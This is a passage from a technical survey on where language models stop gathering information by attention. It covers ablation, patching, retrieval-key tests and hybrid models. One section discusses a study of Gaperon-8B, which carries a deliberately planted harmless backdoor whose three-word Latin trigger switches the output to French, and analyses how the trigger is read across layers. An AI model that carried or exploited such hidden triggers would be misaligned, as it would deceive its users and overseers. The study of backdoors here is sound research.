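| Zero the weight on "303" after the softmax | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Redirect attention to the first token and itself | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap the key and value at "303" for those of "514" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 of "514" |

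(The last row assumes that the new key happens to receive the same score.)

Zeroing the head's output removes what the answer position reads from itself, as well as the constant part of the output that mean replacement would keep. That constant part depends on which prompts are averaged. An average over additions keeps the information that the task is addition, while an average over mixed arithmetic does not.

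Masking "303" before the softmax increases the head's attention weights on all remaining positions, including the equals sign, which may hold a copy of the number. Zeroing the weight after the softmax avoids this, but the remaining weights then sum to 0.7 instead of 1, so the head's output may be unusually small.

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) redirect attention so that a token can attend only to itself and the first token. They reason that heads attend to the first token by default when idle. In six models of about 7 billion parameters, they found that the last token already placed 64% to 80% of its attention on these two positions, averaged over all layers and heads. Redirection therefore resembles an idle head's default behavior, although it strengthens the contribution of both positions.

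The same figures suggest why masking the first token has an effect that Mamidanna and colleagues call "devastating". If a head gives 80% of its weight to the first token, masking that token would make the head's weights on the other tokens five times larger. The damage would then come from these larger weights, not from losing information about the sum, which the first token can't contain because it comes before the numbers.

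Swapping keys and values comes closest to normal operation because the head still reads a number, but it measures a different quantity. The swap replaces the right number with a wrong one and leaves whatever the two prompts share. Even if swapping in all later layers has no effect, the model might still need attention for the shared part.

A harmless ablation is therefore easier to interpret than a damaging one. Zeroing attention removes everything it contributes, so when 99.9% of the sums stay intact from layer 18 on, the model evidently didn't need any of it. When accuracy collapses at layer 17, zeroing alone doesn't show whether the model lost the operands or a constant that later layers rely on. The patches in Yan's study settle this by showing that prompt-specific information moves at the same layer.

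### When late attention makes the answer worse

Zhou and colleagues also show that the criterion depends on what "preserving the answer" means. They tested 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is" and its affirmative counterpart, and counted a response as correct if the right answer had a higher logit than the answer to the other prompt. Llama-3.1-8B got 95.2% of the affirmative prompts right but only 50.5% of the negated ones. Adding "not" still shifted the logits towards the right answer in 97.4% of pairs, so the model did detect the negation.

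They then redirected attention in every layer from a chosen start layer to the last. The table gives the start layer that worked best for negated prompts.

| Model | Layers | Best start layer | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with late attention redirected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 32 | 17 | 50.5% | 67.8% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 32 | 18 | 45.2% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 32 | 21 | 54.0% | 68.7% |
| Gemma-2 | 42 | 27 | 49.7% | 66.1% |
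| Qwen2.5 | 28 | 23 | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 36 | 28 | 55.7% | 64.2% |

Some of this improvement may be luck, since the researchers chose the best of many start layers and reported its result on the same prompts. But the improvement appears in all six models, and experiments on Llama-3.1 with short windows of layers also support it. Redirecting attention around layer 14 harms performance on negated prompts, redirecting it around layer 17 helps, and redirecting it much later has little effect. The researchers conclude that some heads in the middle-to-late layers promote words associated with "amphibian", such as "frog", whether or not the prompt contains "not".

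Disabling late attention in Llama-3.1 from layer 17 changes the answer on at least 17% of the negated prompts, so control has not passed to the answer position, even though accuracy alone makes late attention look dispensable from that layer. To find a handoff, a researcher should compare each output with the model's original answer rather than with the correct answer. Both arithmetic studies keep only prompts that the model gets right, which makes the two comparisons equivalent but discards every prompt on which late attention causes an error.

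The MLPs after the start layer also matter here. When Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to skip all later sublayers, including MLPs, the best accuracy for Llama-3.1 was 53.6%, well below the 67.8% from redirecting attention alone.

### Masking from the front and from the back

The criterion requires a suffix sweep, which extends the mask from the last layer towards the first. Extending it from the first layer towards the last gives different results. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, ran both sweeps on Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during training. Three Latin words (nine tokens) make the model switch from English to French. The researchers zeroed the keys and values of these trigger tokens in a growing range of layers (numbered 0 to 31) and measured the average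 logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens.

In the forward sweep, the model preferred English as soon as the mask covered layer 0, and extending the mask made no difference. In the backward sweep, masking only the late layers had no effect. As the mask grew, the French signal weakened gradually until layer 17. The two sweeps share their endpoints, no mask and a mask in every layer, but differ at every point in between.

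The forward sweep shows when reading has to begin, and the backward sweep shows when it can stop. Here the forward sweep can show little about later layers because masking layer 0 already destroys the behaviour. That mask affects all readers, so it probably stops the pieces of each Latin word from combining. This would fit the researchers' finding that the trigger usually still works when they reorder its three words but not when they scramble the tokens within them.

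Patching also gives a different result from the backward sweep. When Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the trigger and restored only the last position's state, most of the recovery came from restoring it at layers 3 to 7. The signal therefore seems to be at the answer position about ten layers before the masking results indicate that reading can stop.

A possible reconciliation is that attention in layer 17 processes a signal the answer position already holds. The last trigger token is itself the answer position, so masking all nine trigger tokens also stops this position from reading its own key and value. The mask would then disrupt the computation even though nothing remains to be fetched from other positions. Masking only the first eight trigger tokens would test this.

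The method of ablation may also matter. Masking the trigger in layer 17 had a marked effect, but zeroing that layer's entire attention output did not reduce the French signal enough for the researchers to count it as important. With the trigger masked, the heads attend more to the English text before it, and this could push the output towards English, whereas zeroing the attention output adds no such push.

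The handoff depth found by patching depends on how the trigger is corrupted. Restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when the trigger was replaced with random noise, and 47% when it was replaced with common English words. From layer 7 on, the two results differed by only about three percentage points.

### Copying a name in the last layers

In arithmetic, attention stops mattering about halfway through the network. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, describe a task in which the decisive attention happens much later. They gave Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, prompts such as "Here is a fact: Einstein is my friend. Question: What is my friend's name?" and checked whether the model's answer contained the name. They disabled attention by setting selected attention weights to zero after the softmax.

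Removing attention to the name in eight neighbouring layers at a time did little harm in the first half of the network. It did the most harm in two groups of layers, one just past the middle and one at the end, and much less near layer 24. Because attention in the last group is necessary, a suffix sweep would put s* within roughly the last eight layers or at L+1. For this task, the answer position therefore needs attention until nearly the end of the network.

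He and colleagues also tested which layers are sufficient. They replaced the name with a meaningless control word and made the real name available only during a window of 8, 10 or 12 layers. They then inserted the last token's state at the end of the window into a fresh run on the control prompt. Windows in the first half of the model never produced the name, but those in the second half did, and the best 12-layer windows came close to full success. The late layers can therefore extract the name even when it was unavailable in earlier layers.

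They can't do so without earlier attention, though. The researchers let the answer position attend to the name but blocked all the other tokens after the name, such as "is my friend", from doing so. The model then often gave a different name for the same person, such as "George" for Orwell. In two of the five templates it frequently gave a wrong name or none at all. When the prompt listed "apple, mouse, Nobel, and flute" and asked which was a person's name, it answered "Mouse".

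For those two templates, the answer position's attention to the name had dropped sharply in the late layers. When He and colleagues restored these weights to their normal values, nearly all outputs again referred to the right person. The surrounding tokens therefore help the answer position find the name. They mostly don't store it: when the answer position could read only the surrounding tokens, almost every answer was wrong. (Adding a fitting description such as "a physicist" after "Einstein" made some correct answers possible, but "a human" made almost no difference.)

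This early contribution requires very little attention. When the surrounding tokens could attend to the name only in layers 5 and 6, the model produced considerably more exact copies in both templates than when they could not attend to it in any layer. A suffix sweep would miss this effect because it leaves the early layers intact until it has disabled everything above them. The sweep finds the last layer in which the model needs attention, which here is close to the end, but that late attention depends for its success on other tokens having attended to the name about thirty layers earlier.

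The finding that late layers suffice is also limited to names that the model can still recover without the context's help. The window experiment cuts the surrounding tokens off from the name, so He and colleagues first excluded examples in which this cut alone led to a wrong name or an ungrammatical output. They also dropped one of the five templates.

A variant of the experiment shows again how much the ablation method matters. In the main version, layers outside the window couldn't attend to the name's position. When He and colleagues let those layers attend to the control word there, success generally increased, even though the control word competes with the real name. They infer that early attention to the position prepares for the later reading. Another possible explanation is that blocking a position altogether produces states outside the model's normal range, and that attending to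 any word there is less disruptive than attending to none.

### Late attention in general

Before these studies, Artzy and Schwartz proposed in *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) that attention matters mainly in the lower layers. According to the summary of their work in *SHISHULM* (Kumar and Srinivasan, 2025), early layers use attention to gather information from previous tokens, while later layers consolidate it internally. Manipulating representations in the top 30–50% of layers had little effect on performance.

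Kumar and Srinivasan took the idea further and trained models that have no attention in their top third. They replaced the missing sublayers with additional MLPs to keep the number of parameters about the same, and trained models of five sizes on 50 billion tokens each. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was about as good as with full attention. The smallest model (125 million parameters) scored 14.44, compared with 14.55 with full attention, and the largest (1.5 billion) scored 10.54, compared with 10.67. Only the 350-million-parameter model did slightly worse. In tests on the two smallest sizes, performance fell considerably once fewer than about half the attention layers remained.

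A model trained without attention in its late layers has to finish gathering information from earlier tokens before those layers. This result therefore shows that training can move the handoff to an earlier layer with little increase in average prediction error, but not that an ordinary model has finished gathering information by that depth. Qwen3-8B was trained with attention in its last layers, and it uses that attention when it copies a name.

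## Handoff as the conversion of an intermediate result into an answer

To answer "Where is the ball?" from the facts "The ball belongs to Alice" and "Alice is in the office", a model has to identify Alice before it can look up where she is. At a given layer, the answer position might already hold the final answer, "office". It might hold only the intermediate result, "Alice", in which case later layers do the lookup. Or it might hold a pointer to where the decisive fact is in the prompt, such as the 14th row of a list.

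Ordinary patching cannot distinguish these three possibilities. Suppose the base prompt lists the same facts in the same rows but asks about a pen that belongs to Bob. Copying the answer position's state from the source run can produce "office" in all three cases, because later layers can look up either Alice or row 14 in the base prompt and find the same fact. The carried effect R(l) can therefore reach its full value even if the model has not started the second step.

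### The crossed test

In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) remove the ambiguity by rearranging the base prompt's facts. They call the intermediate result a retrieval key, or key for short, which is different from the key vector an attention head computes. In their example, row 14 of the source story places Alice in the office. The question in the base story is where the pen is, and the right answer is the bedroom. The base story also places Alice in the garden, Bob in the kitchen and Carol in the hall, with Bob's fact in row 14.

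The researchers copy the answer position's state from the source run into the base run. If the state holds the finished answer, it promotes "office". If it holds the key, later layers look up Alice among the base story's facts and promote "garden". If it holds a row pointer, later layers find Bob's fact and promote "kitchen". Copying only the word "ball" would achieve nothing, because the base story gives no location for the ball's owner.

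None of the three possibilities predicts "hall", so it serves as the reference candidate. A patch can raise or lower the logits of all places at once, and subtracting the change for "hall" removes that common shift. If Δ is the change in a place's logit caused by the patch, the three effects are:

- key effect κ = Δ(garden) − Δ(hall)
- position effect π = Δ(kitchen) − Δ(hall)
- source-answer effect α = Δ(office) − Δ(hall), which the paper calls the donor-answer effect

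With invented numbers, patching just before and just after an attention layer might give:

| Patch | Δ office | Δ garden | Δ kitchen | Δ hall | κ | π | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the layer | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| After the layer | 3.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 3.0 |

Before the layer, the state works mainly as a key. After it, the state works as an answer.

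Most experiments use 200 generated stories, across which the key and the row vary independently. Each place serves in turn as the key's answer, the row's answer and the reference, so a model's preference for one place can't be mistaken for retrieval. The names are illustrative, and in the main task the facts are 17 mappings such as "Key NOG -> Value CFG" and "Key CFG -> Value 39". The matching base prompt maps CFG to 32 and has 38 in the source fact's row, so the answer predicts 39, the key predicts 32 and the row predicts 38. A second task uses friends and apartment numbers, and a third uses objects, owners and places.

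Unlike the arithmetic studies, this study keeps prompts that the model gets wrong. A model qualifies if it answers at least 60% of the source and base prompts correctly. The wrong answers don't seem to create the effect. In one model, Nemotron-H, the key effect is 1.34 logits on the stories where it answers every prompt correctly and 1.07 logits on the rest.

### Locating the conversion

Kale and colleagues repeat the patch at the input of every layer, counting layers from 0. The step at layer l is

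Δα(l) = α(l+1) − α(l)

and the resolving layer is the layer with the largest step. These are steps along one cumulative curve, so they don't double-count in the way that the effects of separately patched layers can. As with R(l), a layer that consists only of an MLP always has a step of zero.

The conversion band runs from the layer where the cumulative rise passes 10% to the layer where it passes 90%, counting only positive steps. To measure how widely the rise spreads over the attention layers, the researchers take each attention layer's share p(l) of their summed positive steps and compute

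effective attention count = exp(−Σ p(l) · ln p(l))

The sum is the Shannon entropy of the shares. If one layer carries the whole rise, the count is 1, and if two layers carry half each, it is 2. Here is an invented example in which every layer has attention:

| Layer | Step in α | Share | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 21 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 22 | 2.8 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
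| 23 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 24 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The resolving layer is 22 and the conversion band is layers 21–22. The entropy is about 0.87, so the effective count is e^0.87, or about 2.4. Four layers contribute, two of them very little.

### Twelve models with different amounts of attention

The test is most informative in hybrid language models, which replace most attention layers with recurrent layers. A recurrent layer keeps a fixed-size memory that it updates at each token, so attention is no longer the only way to bring information from earlier tokens to the answer position. Sequential hybrids alternate attention and recurrent layers, while parallel hybrids combine the two within each layer. Kale and colleagues tested five sequential hybrids, two parallel hybrids and five dense transformers, which have attention in every layer and no recurrence. Eleven models qualified on both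 the mapping and the apartment task and one on the mapping task only, giving 23 depth profiles. The table shows seven models on the mapping task.

| Model | Layers with attention | Resolving layer | Conversion band | Effective attention count | Key effect before the resolving layer | Share lost across it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B (sequential) | 4 of 52 | 40 | 29–40 | 1.9 | 1.13 | 155% |
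| Granite-H (sequential) | 4 of 40 | 35 | 25–35 | 1.8 | 1.07 | 129% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B (sequential) | 6 of 52 | 33 | 33–42 | 1.7 | 1.06 | 85% |
| RecurrentGemma-9B (sequential) | 12 of 38 | 29 | 26–31 | 2.0 | 0.83 | 56% |
| Falcon-H1-7B (parallel) | 44 of 44 | 29 | 29–33 | 3.2 | 0.68 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (dense) | 28 of 28 | 22 | 22–24 | 2.9 | 0.90 | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (dense) | 32 of 32 | 16 | 16–24 | 7.1 | 1.05 | 24% |

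In all 23 profiles, the key effect peaks at the input of the resolving layer and falls across it. The key could have been most usable anywhere in the conversion band, which covers a median of seven layers. The largest step matches the key's peak in all nine model families, whereas it would match in about three if it fell at random on one of the attention layers in the band. The exact location of the peak is less certain in some models, such as Granite-H, where the key effect is only 0.01 logits higher at layer 35 than at layer 33.

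In Nemotron-H, attention layers carry 95% of the rise in the source-answer effect, although only four of the 28 layers that can move information between tokens are attention layers. In the other sequential hybrids, recurrent layers carry at most an eighth of the rise. In a dense transformer, attention layers necessarily carry all of it.

Across both tasks, the effective attention count ranges from 1.7 to 2.0 in the sequential hybrids and from 2.9 to 8.0 in the models with attention in every layer. Each sequential hybrid has only two attention layers in its conversion band, so the low counts partly reflect how little attention is available there. The models also differ in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

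### What it means to consume a key

Kale and colleagues say that the resolving layer "consumes" the key, a term they define by what the rest of the network can still do with the state. The information itself largely survives. After the fall, a linear probe still picks the right key out of three in 62% to 86% of stories, depending on the model, compared with 33% for guessing.

The share of the key effect lost at the resolving layer therefore depends on which layers follow it. In Llama-3.1-8B, 15 more attention layers follow, and the key effect falls by only 24% on the mapping task and 12% on the apartment task. In Nemotron-H-8B, the 4B Nemotron-H and Granite-H, no attention layers follow, and the effect falls by more than 100%, meaning that the patch now promotes the key's answer less than the reference. A dense transformer must lose the whole key effect after its last attention layer, since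 no later layer could look up Alice. In a hybrid, later recurrent layers could in principle use the key, so the architecture doesn't guarantee the complete fall seen on these tasks.

In Nemotron-H, a probe can first read the key at attention layer 29, eleven layers before the key has its greatest effect. In all five sequential hybrids, probe accuracy rises most across an attention layer. Attention therefore seems to help produce the key as well as convert it into an answer.

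### Testing that the state acts as a key

The researchers tested this interpretation with a control they call rebinding, in which they kept the source state fixed and moved Alice to a different place in the base story. In Nemotron-H, the answer predicted by Alice's new location ranked first among seven candidates in 86% of cases, against 14% by chance. When a row pointer favoured a competing answer, the key's answer still ranked first in 39% of cases. The state seems to carry both key and position information, and the balance varies by model. At its peak, the key effect is about three times the position effect in Nemotron-H, while the two are equal in Qwen2.5-7B. In Qwen2.5-14B, the position effect is larger on the mapping task.

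Another control replaced the source state with one from a different source prompt. If the two prompts shared only the key, the patch multiplied the odds of the key's answer against the base story's other candidates by 3.4 in Nemotron-H. If they shared only the final answer or only the row, the patch reduced those odds.

Kale and colleagues tested how the key reaches the resolving layer by using two source stories that have the same answer in the same row but lead to different keys, Alice and Bob. During the Alice run in Nemotron-H, they replaced the outputs of three recurrent layers at the answer position with those from the Bob run. They let the run continue to layer 40 and then copied its state into the base story. This left 10% of the normal lookup for Alice, while replacing three comparison layers left 72%.

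In the same-key control, the replacement outputs came from a run with the same key but a different answer, and 99% of the lookup survived. So the loss depends on changing the key, not just on inserting outputs from another run. The evidence that these layers are enough to install a new key is weaker, because the lookup for Bob reached 31% of its normal strength, compared with 26% for the comparison layers.

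At layer 40, a few attention heads carry out the conversion. Kale and colleagues recorded how the patch changes each head's output. Adding only the changes from eight selected heads to an otherwise normal base run reproduced nearly all of the key effect. Holding all 32 heads at their base outputs removed the effect. Giving the heads their source-run outputs also removed most of it, so they must be looking up the key in the base story rather than passing along something computed in the source story.

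### A key that the model converts twice

In Nemotron-3-Nano-30B (Nano), the handoff is split between two attention layers. The key effect falls across attention layer 33, rebuilds mainly at recurrent layer 37, and falls again across attention layer 42. Layer 33 is the resolving layer because its step is larger, but layer 42 accounts for most of the remaining rise.

Layer 37's contribution is hard to see while layer 33 still has a usable key. The researchers therefore replaced the earlier recurrent layers' outputs with their outputs for a question that leads to a person with no stated location. The story's facts stayed in place, so the later layers could still work out the key, and part of the lookup survived at layer 42. When the researchers also replaced layer 37's output, they removed 64% of the surviving part (95% interval 48% to 85%), while replacing layer 39's output removed none of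 it. Restoring layer 37's output recovered 57% of the loss. A report that identified only the resolving layer would miss this second route.

### Retrieval after the last attention layer

The sequential hybrids end with several recurrent layers that have no attention after them. Most of these are of a type called Mamba-2, whose memory works much like a lookup table. At each token t, the layer updates its memory m and reads an output y:

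m(t) = a(t) · m(t−1) + B(t) x(t)ᵀ

y(t) = m(t)ᵀ C(t)

Each token writes a value x under an address B, and the factor a makes older entries decay. The current token computes a query C. Expanding the recursion gives

y(t) = Σ [a(s+1) · … · a(t)] · [C(t) · B(s)] · x(s), summed over s ≤ t

so values whose addresses match the query contribute most. This resembles attention without the softmax, and the answer position could use it to retrieve a fact.

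Kale and colleagues tested this by changing what the memory contains. The test prompt asks where the ball is, and Alice, its owner, is in the garden. They ran the prompt twice, each time replacing the memories of all recurrent layers after the last attention layer. The replacements came from two stories that both ask about Carol's cup and have the answer "hall". One story places Alice in the garden and Bob in the kitchen, and the other swaps their locations. If the layers look up Alice in their memory, the swap should shift the answer towards "kitchen".

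The exchange raised the odds of "kitchen" over "garden" in four of the seven hybrids tested, by a factor of 2.7 in Nemotron-H, about 1.7 in Granite-4.0-H-Small, 1.5 in Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 and 1.3 in Nano. Exchanging two places unrelated to the question changed the odds in Nemotron-H by a factor of only 1.06. When the researchers moved the facts to other rows, the answer depended more on Alice than on the row.

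The memory normally shifts the odds without changing the answer, because attention has already put "garden" well ahead. When the researchers removed the last attention layer's contribution at the answer position, the exchange made "kitchen" the top answer in 22 percentage points more of the stories in Nemotron-H, but only 1.4 in Nano. On ordinary prompts, Nemotron-H can mostly do without its five final recurrent layers. Replacing their outputs with averages lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for five earlier recurrent layers.

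It is unclear why only some hybrids do this. Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 shows no such retrieval, although NVIDIA pruned and distilled it to make the 9B version. Nemotron-H retrieves places but almost no numbers, even when each number is a single token.

The result means that, after a hybrid's last attention layer, a complete cut must include both the answer position's state and the memories of the remaining recurrent layers. The output depends on both, so patching the state alone may not produce the total effect. Cumulative attention ablation does not remove these memories, so a hybrid that keeps its answer with attention off may still be using information from earlier tokens.

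### Two-step recall from stored knowledge

Research on two-step questions began with facts that the model has to recall from its weights. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model has to identify John Lennon, called the bridge entity in this literature, and then recall Yoko Ono. The MLPs at the answer position could perform the second step without reading another token. The crossed test is also hard to apply here, because rearranging a prompt doesn't change what the weights encode about Lennon's marriage. Most studies therefore measure when each name becomes readable.

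Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested LLaMA-2 models on 45,595 such questions. Replacing a description of another person with a description of the bridge entity increased the internal signal for that entity's name in about 70% of cases. In about 60% of cases, artificially strengthening this signal brought the model's answer closer to the one it gives when the prompt names the entity. Both tests succeeded in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. That is close to the 42% expected if the two results were independent, but for some kinds of question the joint rate exceeded 80%.

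Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, examined whether the two steps are resolved in order across the layers. They used Patchscopes, a method that copies a hidden state into a separate prompt and has the model generate a description of what it represents. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity was first readable on average at layer 7.7, at the end of the phrase that describes it, and the final answer at layer 16.9, at the last token. They concluded that the model resolves the two steps in sequence.

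Their figures for the last token alone are less clear. The bridge entity first became readable there at layer 18.2 on average, slightly later than the answer. These averages cover different sets of questions, because the method often fails to read one name or the other, but they don't show that Lennon reaches the last token before the model finds Ono. The model might also convert the bridge entity into the answer without ever representing it at the last token in a form that Patchscopes can read.

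Biran and colleagues suspected that models fail some two-step questions because they find the bridge entity too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the second fact. They copied a later layer's state back into an earlier layer at the same position, which gave the model more layers to process it. This corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token. They counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer, so these figures are upper limits for any fixed pair.

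Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, found that the intermediate result can also compete with the answer. They gave Llama2-7B prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is" and compared the scores of the correct answer and two wrong ones. The correct answer scored highest in 52.3% of 568 cases, and the bridge entity, here Mozart's mother, in 42.4%. In the failures, late layers drew strongly on the state at "mother", which raised the correct answer's score but raised the bridge entity's more. Yu and colleagues regard this as partial support for the idea that the second step comes too late.

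A strict order, with intermediate results before the answer, is harder to defend for longer chains. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four steps. For two-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the first bridge entity was readable on average at layer 4.6 (at the end of the question's subject) and the answer at layer 10.1 (at the last token). For four-step questions, the order reversed, with the answer readable at layer 4.2 and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and that later attention selects among them.

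An answer readable at layer 4 may have little to do with how the model reaches its prediction. The last words of a question can make some answers likely before the model has worked through the chain. Biran and colleagues excluded questions that the model could answer without the first entity or the first relation. Liu and colleagues instead required the model to answer every single-step question correctly, which doesn't rule out such shortcuts.

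Liu and colleagues also tested whether the early signal matters by replacing activations with ones from a run with a corrupted subject. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer activations had more effect at the last tokens than at the subject. In Llama 3, which has the clearer reversal, it had much less effect at the last tokens than at the subject. The early answer may therefore contribute little in Llama 3, even though it is easiest to see there.

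## Comparing handoff depth across tasks and models

For three-digit sums in Llama-3-8B, patching and ablation give the same handoff depth because nearly all of the change happens in one layer. When the change is spread over several layers, different criteria can give different depths for the same model and task.

### One profile, four depths

The table shows invented results for a 32-layer model, with layers numbered from 1. The prompts differ only in the token just before the answer position, so only these two positions have different states in the two runs. The second and third columns give the share of the total effect produced by copying one position's source state into the base run. The last column gives accuracy on prompts that the unmodified model answers correctly. No layer outside the table raises the answer position's share by more than 0.1.

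| State after layer | Answer position patched | Source token patched | Accuracy with attention off in all later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.21 | 0.97 | 2% |
| 16 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 6% |
| 17 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 14% |
| 18 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 19% |
| 19 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 24% |
| 20 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 30% |
| 21 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 35% |
| 22 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 86% |
| 23 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 92% |
| 24 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 95.5% |
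| 25 | 0.97 | 0.06 | 98% |
| 26 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 99.2% |

The answer position passes 50% of the total effect at layer 17, and its curve crosses the source token's at layer 20. The largest single step, 0.21, is at layer 22. With a tolerance of 1%, ablating attention is harmless only from layer 27 on.

These depths span nine layers, more than a quarter of the network. In Gemma-3-4B, the handoff was only about three layers deeper for two-step questions than for capitals. Changing the criterion can therefore easily hide a difference between tasks or create a false one.

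The depths also depend on the cutoffs and on measurement error. Raising the threshold from 50% to 60% moves the first depth from layer 17 to layer 19, and raising it to 90% moves it to layer 22. With a tolerance of 5% instead of 1%, the last layer whose attention the model needs is layer 24. The depth of the largest step is the least stable here, because the step at layer 17 is only 0.04 smaller, so a small error could move that depth by five layers.

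The direction of patching affects the measured handoff depth just as much. Since only two positions differ, noising the answer position gives 1 minus the source token's share. The result is 0.19 after layer 17, 0.44 after layer 21 and 0.78 after layer 22, so noising reaches 50% five layers later than denoising. The crossover at layer 20 lies between them because it is where the average of the two directions reaches 50%.

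### What has to match

Before comparing two depths, a researcher should check that the experiments agree on:

- the definition, including its threshold or tolerance
- the direction of patching
- the output measure, such as a logit difference or exact-answer accuracy
- the kind of prompt pair (in Gaperon-8B, the depth depended on how the researchers corrupted the trigger)
- the numbering of layers
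- the tokens patched, such as the answer position alone or every position after the source token

Numbering is the easiest of these to overlook. Papers number a state after the layer that outputs it or the layer that receives it, and count from 0 or from 1. The state between the 17th and 18th layers can therefore have three different numbers:

| | Counting from 0 | Counting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
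| Layer that outputs the state | 16 | 17 |
| Layer that receives the state | 17 | 18 |

Layer numbering in software can add another error. A model with N layers typically returns N+1 hidden states, because the first is the embedding. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, drops the embedding before numbering the layers and warns that indexing the full list directly makes every layer number off by one. A one-layer shift can determine whether an ablation destroys the answer or leaves it intact, as it does for addition in Llama-3-8B.

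Researchers also need to normalise averages in the same way across studies. They can divide the average carried effect by the average total effect, or calculate a share for each prompt pair and average the shares. Suppose a patch recovers 5 of 10 logits on one pair and 1 logit on another pair whose total effect is only 0.5. The first method gives 6/10.5, or 57%. The second averages 50% and 200%, which gives 125%. The second pair dominates this result even though its total effect is close to zero. Dividing the average carried effect by the average total effect avoids this. Researchers who need a share for each pair should set a minimum total effect in advance and report how many pairs they exclude.

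### Absolute depth, relative depth and the number of attention layers

Two tasks in the same model can be compared directly by layer number. For models with different numbers of layers, comparison is harder. Relative depth divides the layer number by the total, so layer 17 of 32 has a relative depth of 0.53. The same relative depth in the 62-layer Gemma-3-27B is layer 33, where patching the newline most often changed the rhyme. This match means little, because layer 17 is the last attention layer that a sum requires, while layer 33 is where an intermediate token's influence peaks.

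Relative depth also depends on how layers are numbered. If numbering starts at 0, dividing the last layer's number by the total number of layers gives 0.83 in a six-layer model and 0.97 in a 36-layer model, although both are final layers. Dividing by the total minus one gives 1 in both cases.

Handoff depth in hybrid models should also be counted in attention layers, because most of their layers have no attention. On the mapping task, the resolving layer is layer 40 of 52 in Nemotron-H-8B and layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, counting from 0. Layer 40 is the last of Nemotron-H's four attention layers, while layer 16 is the 17th of Llama's 32. The number of attention layers up to the handoff shows how many opportunities the model has had to read earlier tokens by attention, and the number after it shows how many remain. (The effective attention count instead measures how widely the conversion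 is spread over attention layers.) Relative depth better shows how much of the network is left for further processing. Neither measure is complete for a hybrid, because recurrent layers can also bring in earlier information.

### Sharp curves, gradual curves and uncertainty

Exact-answer accuracy can make a gradual change look sudden because it records only which answer has the highest logit. If the logit difference rises evenly over eleven layers and changes sign at the same layer on every prompt, the share of source answers can jump from 0% to 100% at that layer.

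Averaging over prompts can have the opposite effect. Suppose that on each of five prompts, the effect of patching the answer position jumps from 0 to its full value of 1 in a single layer, but that this layer is 14, 16, 18, 20 or 22, depending on the prompt. The average rises by 0.2 at each of these layers, which looks like a gradual handoff even though no prompt has one. The average would be identical if the effect rose by 0.2 at each of these layers on every prompt. When every curve is a single jump, the average after layer l is the share of prompts that have handed off by layer l.

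It is therefore better to calculate a depth for each prompt pair and report the median and spread, along with the number of pairs that never meet the criterion or meet it more than once. Curves for single prompts are noisier, which is a particular problem if the criterion is the largest step, so the average curve is still worth showing as well.

A bootstrap that resamples prompt pairs can give an interval for the depth:

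1. Draw as many pairs as the original sample has, with replacement, keeping the results for all layers of a pair together.
2. Recalculate the depth from the drawn pairs.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the depths.

If two models run on the same pairs, each draw should use the same pairs for both and record the difference in depth. Pairs that share a template or source sentence aren't independent, and neither are several completions of the same prompt, so each such group should stay together in the draw.

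An interval can also mislead when two layers have similarly large steps. In the invented profile above, resampling might place the largest step mostly at layers 17 and 22. An interval of 17 to 22 would suggest that layer 19 is a good guess, although the step there is only 0.04. Reporting how often each layer has the largest step across resamples would show the problem.

### A handoff layer defined by geometry

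Henry uses "handoff layer" for a different idea. His study covers 17 concepts, such as sentiment, negation and certainty, in 29 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each concept has about 250 pairs of passages, one that expresses the concept and one that does not. At each layer, he calculates a direction for the concept by subtracting the average last-token state of the passages without it from the average for the passages with it, then scaling the result to length 1. He also measures how far apart the two groups are, relative to the spread within each.

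This separation rises and falls with depth. Henry divides the layers into regions at the low points between its peaks, so that a concept has about 2.2 regions per model on average. Each region has a handoff layer:

L_H = min(end + 1, N − 1)

Here `end` is the region's last layer and `N` is the number of layers, which are numbered from 0. The handoff layer is the first layer after the region, or the model's last layer if the region includes it.

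Henry describes this as the point where the direction stops rotating, but the formula doesn't include any measure of rotation. The first version of the paper (May 2026) claimed that the layer was found using a rotation threshold. The second version (August 2026) withdraws that claim because the code never used such a threshold.

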